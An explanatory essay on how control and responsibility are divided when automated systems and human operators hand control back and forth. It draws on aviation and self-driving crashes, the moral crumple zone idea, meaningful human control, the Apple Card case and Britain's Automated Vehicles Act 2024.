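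Privacy protections can leave gaps in the record when the user takes over. OpenAI's Operator, for example, stops taking screenshots while the user types a password. This is sensible, and the log can still show when the takeover began and ended. Investigators would then know who was acting during the gap without seeing the password.

It is harder to tell who held control when an agent writes a script that runs every night. The script may delete something weeks after the session has ended, when neither the user nor the agent is choosing anything. A record of who started the script is useful only if it can also be traced to the session in which the agent wrote it.

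### When the holder is not the explanation

When control is blended, a record that names a single holder is inaccurate. For the robot that hit the pillar, the record should contain both commands and the share of control each had. An investigator could then see that the rule for combining them is what needs explaining. Regulation 157's entry for weakened driver input provides only part of this information, because it does not have to include how much the car weakened the input.

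In other cases one party clearly has control but has inherited a situation with no good way out. How much room a robot needs to stop depends on its speed *v* and how hard it can brake, *a*:

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

Suppose the robot with the crate was moving at 0.4 metres a second and could slow by 1 metre per second each second. It needed 8 centimetres to stop. At that speed it travelled 1.2 metres in the three seconds before the collision, so the software had plenty of room to stop it after taking over.

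Now suppose the operator had been driving at 0.8 metres a second, and the software took control 25 centimetres from the crate. The robot needs 32 centimetres to stop at that speed, so even if the software brakes immediately, the robot hits the crate at about 0.37 metres a second. The record correctly shows that the software had control at the collision, but the software may have made the best choice available. To explain the collision, the investigator has to ask why the operator was driving so fast near a crate, and perhaps why the software waited so long.

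An investigator can allow for this by finding the last moment when somebody could still have prevented the collision and asking who had control then. But that moment can be misleading too. In the second version, it was roughly a tenth of a second before the takeover. The operator was steering then, but no person can react that quickly. It is more useful to examine the choice of speed several seconds earlier.

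The person recorded as in control may also have been unable to act. A driver who is given control half a second before impact can do very little. The Lion Air captain had more time, but nobody had told him about the software that kept pushing the nose down. A useful record would therefore include how long the new holder had to act, what signal they received and whether they responded.

Legal terms can hide who held control. According to Stender-Vorwachs and Steege (2017), German law usually understands the driver as the person who is steering at the moment of the accident and has actual power over the wheel. The Road Traffic Act, as reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1 - 6g*, also counts anyone who activates and uses an automated driving function as the driver, even while they are not steering by hand. An investigator who reads "driver" in a file therefore cannot assume that the person was choosing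 where the car went, which is a separate question from whether that person should answer for the crash.

In some accidents, it hardly matters who held control. If a crate falls from a shelf onto a stationary robot, the investigator should look at the shelf. The investigator should start by asking who had control only when someone's choice needs explaining, because the answer determines whose reasons to look for. A mistake at this step is hard to catch later, because the wrong party's reasons can often plausibly explain the action, as the navigation software's could for the operator's turn.

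Knowing who held control does not show whether they had the time and information to choose differently. In the first version of the crate collision, the software had almost three seconds to stop the robot, but its map showed nothing to stop for. The operator knew about the crate, but the joypad had no effect during that time.

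## Whether holding control means being responsible

In the hypothetical collision, the software had been steering for three seconds when the robot hit the crate. If whoever holds control is responsible, because they choose the action, then the operator is not to blame.

This view is attractive because it seems unfair to blame people for choices they did not make, and because people who expect to answer for what they control have a reason to control it carefully. When an operator drives a robot into a wall by joypad, the view also clearly and plausibly implies that the operator is responsible.

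Holding whoever has control responsible is much less helpful when software has control, since nobody can usefully fine a navigation program. Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) argue in *Let Me Take Over* that the people and organisations who develop, deploy and use such a system can answer for it, but that current law and morality do not settle which of them should. They also separate responsibility, which includes duties to prevent harm, from accountability, which means explaining afterwards what happened and facing the consequences. An operator may have a duty to watch a robot without being the right person to account for everything it did.

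### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people often blame whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame for a system they could only partly control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of a crucial water level, and the operators, thinking there was too much water, shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor's core melted. Newspapers and officials emphasised human error, mostly meaning the operators' mistakes. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged equipment that started the accident, and had told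 workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. Another tried to correct this, but neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

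The Air France pilots had control, and Elish accepts that they had enough information to recover, so the case does not clear them of responsibility. But it shows why having control for the last few minutes should not make them responsible for everything that made those minutes difficult. Elish adds that the autopilot's certification made the pilots easy to blame. Under the rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

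In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. The software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The driver, whom police accused of streaming a television show at the time, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

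She had the authority to take control but did not have control when the software made its mistake. If she was watching a programme, she failed to do her job. But people are generally bad at monitoring a car that seldom needs help, and Uber had designed the job.

Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish also describes a case in which the manufacturer was blamed instead. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries. Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents, when people want an explanation before investigators have one.

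Headlines are also an uncertain guide to what the public believes. Edmond Awad and colleagues tested people's judgements directly in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). The result is in the direction Elish's argument would predict, but it concerns drivers who did make a mistake, so it is evidence that people assign blame unequally, not that they blame innocent drivers.

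### Two conditions for meaningful human control

If holding control is a poor guide to responsibility, something else must connect people with what a system does. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control". The term comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a person who merely authorised each strike would have little influence over it.

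In Methnani and colleagues' summary, the first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons people have. The second, tracing, requires that the system's conduct can be traced back to at least one person who is aware of their responsibility and accepts it.

A system can meet both conditions while nobody is steering. When Auto GCAS pulls a fighter up to avoid the ground, it responds to the pilot's reasons for wanting to survive. It also responds to any reasons for flying low, because it waits as long as it can before acting. It meets the tracing condition too if the people who approved it understand what it does and accept responsibility for it.

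A person can also operate the controls without having meaningful control. The Lion Air captain kept raising the nose, but the software kept responding to a faulty sensor rather than to what he was trying to do.

In the crate collision, tracking failed because the software treated careful driving as a lack of progress. Tracing might lead to the engineer who set the limit for lost progress, provided the engineer understood that a careful operator could lose the steering because of it.

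Tracing alone offers little protection against a moral crumple zone. A company could train an employee to understand that they are responsible for a system, and have them sign a form accepting this, without giving them any way to change what the system does. The company would then have someone to blame, but the system would be no more responsive to human reasons. The person to whom the system's actions are traced also needs enough power to influence them.

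### Stating who may transfer what to whom

Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy helps meet these conditions. A robot cannot pass control back and forth safely unless its designers have decided who may transfer control of what, to whom, when and why, and what information each party needs to take over. After an accident, an investigator can use the same decisions to work out whom to ask, so the researchers call variable autonomy "accountability by design". They would extend the exercise beyond the operator and the robot to developers, managers and policymakers.

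This is a good argument for writing the roles down, but a clear role can still be unreasonable. Uber's safety driver had an explicit duty to monitor the car and take over in an emergency, and that clarity made it easier to blame her. Methnani and colleagues partly anticipate this problem. They say that whoever receives control must be capable, available and authorised, and that designers cannot assume a person will respond. These requirements do more to prevent unfair blame than the written list of roles does.

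In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) ask who should be accountable if control over a robot changes unexpectedly, a problem that doesn't arise when a robot's level of autonomy is fixed. One of their examples is a care robot that helps older people take their medicine. Someone with dementia may miss a dose if the robot does too little, while someone else may lose some independence if it does too much. If the robot changes its own level of autonomy and a dose is missed, a relative has to ask who decided how much help to give, as well as who forgot the pill. Reinmund and colleagues found few, if any, earlier studies that connected responsibility with variable autonomy.

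### A credit card with nobody steering

Methnani and colleagues test their argument on the Apple Card, a credit card for which Goldman Sachs supplied the lending system. Some women received much lower credit limits than their husbands, even though some had better credit scores. When customers complained, staff told them an algorithm had made the decision and they could not challenge it. New York's financial regulator investigated and did not find unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to complaints.

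Apple's representatives could not explain the decisions because they had no insight into Goldman Sachs's system. Methnani and colleagues propose that a named employee should be able to inspect a disputed decision, explain it and, if necessary, take it over from the software.

This can be described as a transfer of control. After a complaint, the employee rather than the software chooses the credit limit. The applicant can trigger the transfer but has no authority over it.

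However, this solution depends little on variable autonomy. A bank could let software make every decision and still employ someone to explain the results, and those explanations would have answered many of the complaints. The companies did give reasons for each decision once the regulator stepped in, so the reasons could be found, but nobody who dealt with customers had the job of finding them.

The case also counts against the view that responsibility follows control. Methnani and colleagues argue, plausibly, that Apple accepted responsibility when it launched the card, even though its staff had no control over the credit limits. A company that sells a decision under its own name cannot excuse itself by saying it does not understand how its supplier makes that decision.

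### Measuring whether responsibility can be traced

Ruben Verhagen and colleagues have tried to measure whether a human-robot team meets the tracing condition. *Variable autonomy for human-robot teaming* (Theodorou, Chiou and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. People work with robots in a simulation in which the division of tasks changes. The researchers analyse the participants' responses during and after the simulation, using subjective and objective measures of traceability, then interview them about the reasons for the outcome and how to improve the arrangement. Verhagen and colleagues illustrated the method with firefighters.

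Both kinds of measure are useful because they can disagree. A firefighter may feel fully responsible for a robot but be wrong about what it will do next, or may understand the robot well but still regard its decisions as somebody else's. It is better to find either problem in a simulation than after a fire. A complete test would also put similar questions to designers and managers, since they, rather than the firefighter, may be responsible.

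### How Britain divides liability

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles in advance who answers for what in a self-driving car, separating the responsibilities of the person in the driving seat from those of the company behind the car. It defines control as control of the vehicle's motion. A car counts as travelling autonomously only if its equipment has control and nobody is monitoring the car or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A driver who has to supervise the car therefore gets none of the protection described below.

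Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company generally responsible for ensuring that the car can still drive itself safely and legally. The company must be reputable, financially sound and competent. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat is the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the car but is not doing so.

If the car runs a red light by itself, the user-in-charge commits no driving offence. The government instead considers whether a human driver would have committed an offence by doing the same thing, regardless of the driver's state of mind. If so, the car has committed a "traffic infraction". The government can then order the company to prevent a repetition or compensate other road users, or impose a financial penalty on it. It can also suspend or withdraw the car's authorisation.

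The user-in-charge is still responsible for matters that do not depend on how the car drives, such as being qualified and fit to drive, paying tolls, and not leaving the car parked illegally. Users lose their immunity if they tamper with the car so that it drives itself where it is not authorised to. Some journeys will have no user-in-charge, and for these a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems.

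### Liability during a handover

The hardest cases arise when the car issues a transition demand. The Act doesn't specify how many seconds the user has to respond, but the period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take over. The car must keep driving safely and legally during that period, then give a further warning and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

*Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), the second part of the Act, sets out what this means for the user. Suppose that a car allows 10 seconds:

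| What happens | Who has control | Can the user be guilty of a driving offence? |
|---|---|---|
| The car runs a red light 4 seconds after the demand | Car | No |
| The user takes over at 6 seconds, but the car has already swerved and a collision follows | User | No, if the user then drives as well as a careful and competent driver could |
| The user takes over at 6 seconds and carelessly hits a cyclist | User | Yes |
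| The user has not responded after 12 seconds, and the car commits an offence | Car | Yes, unless the car failed to deal safely with the lack of response |

In the first and third cases, liability follows control. In the second, the user has control but is not liable for a situation that the car created. This exception is sensible for the same reason that it would be unfair to blame software that took over a robot when it was already too close to a crate to stop.

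In the last case, the user can be liable while the car has control. The law then treats the user as a driver who did nothing, but not as having caused movements the car made by itself. This seems fair if the user heard the demand and ignored it. It is harsher on someone who was trying to respond but needed 11 seconds, and takeover times vary widely between drivers. The Act reduces this risk by requiring a long enough period and a safe response from the car, but only as far as the government considers reasonably practicable.

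The burden of proof could also create a moral crumple zone. A user who claims immunity must prove that the car was driving itself at the time and, generally, that the transition period had not ended. Without a reliable record of who held control, an innocent user might be unable to prove this.

### How much of the Act is in force

As of 12 June 2026, the official text of the Automated Vehicles Act still marked the rules on authorisation and the user's immunity as not in force, so they did not yet protect anyone in Britain. The government cannot authorise a car until a statement of safety principles has taken effect. Consultation on a draft was due to run until 9 September, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a July summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Under its *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme*, the government aims to implement the Act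 in 2027.

Some parts take effect earlier. A permit scheme for automated taxis and buses began on 15 May 2026. From 7 January 2027, companies will not be allowed to market a car as "self-driving" unless the government has listed or authorised it as such. This should make it harder to sell people cars they wrongly believe they don't need to watch.

London's first robotaxi service did not use the permit scheme. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that the cars, which Wayve runs with Uber, are licensed as private hire vehicles and so must legally have a human on board. That person cannot rely on the new immunity and is in much the same position as the safety driver in Arizona.

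### Authority without control

The law often holds people responsible for a machine they are not controlling, on the grounds that they could have taken control. American aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even though autopilots do much of the flying. In robotics terms, the person with switching authority is responsible even when the machine holds control. This is reasonable if the pilot knows what the automation is doing and has time to overrule it, but much less reasonable if either condition is not met.

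The British Act moves away from this principle. A user-in-charge has the authority to take over at any time but need not watch the road, so failing to use that authority is not a driving offence until a transition period has ended. Suppose a user looks up, sees a child step into the road with time to brake, and does nothing. Under the Act, the user would commit no driving offence if the car hit the child, though most people would probably still think the user had done something seriously wrong.

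The law has a practical reason to be more lenient than moral judgement here. If users could be prosecuted for not intervening, they would have to watch the road constantly, and the company could blame them whenever its car failed. Protecting users in general means that a few will escape punishment for failures that were entirely their own.

Coding agents raise the same question, but no comparable law applies to them. A programmer who approves a dangerous command has used her authority, so she bears some responsibility for the result. But Anthropic's study of permission prompts found that people who have already answered many prompts seldom catch a dangerous command. A company that knows this and still relies on her approval shares the responsibility.
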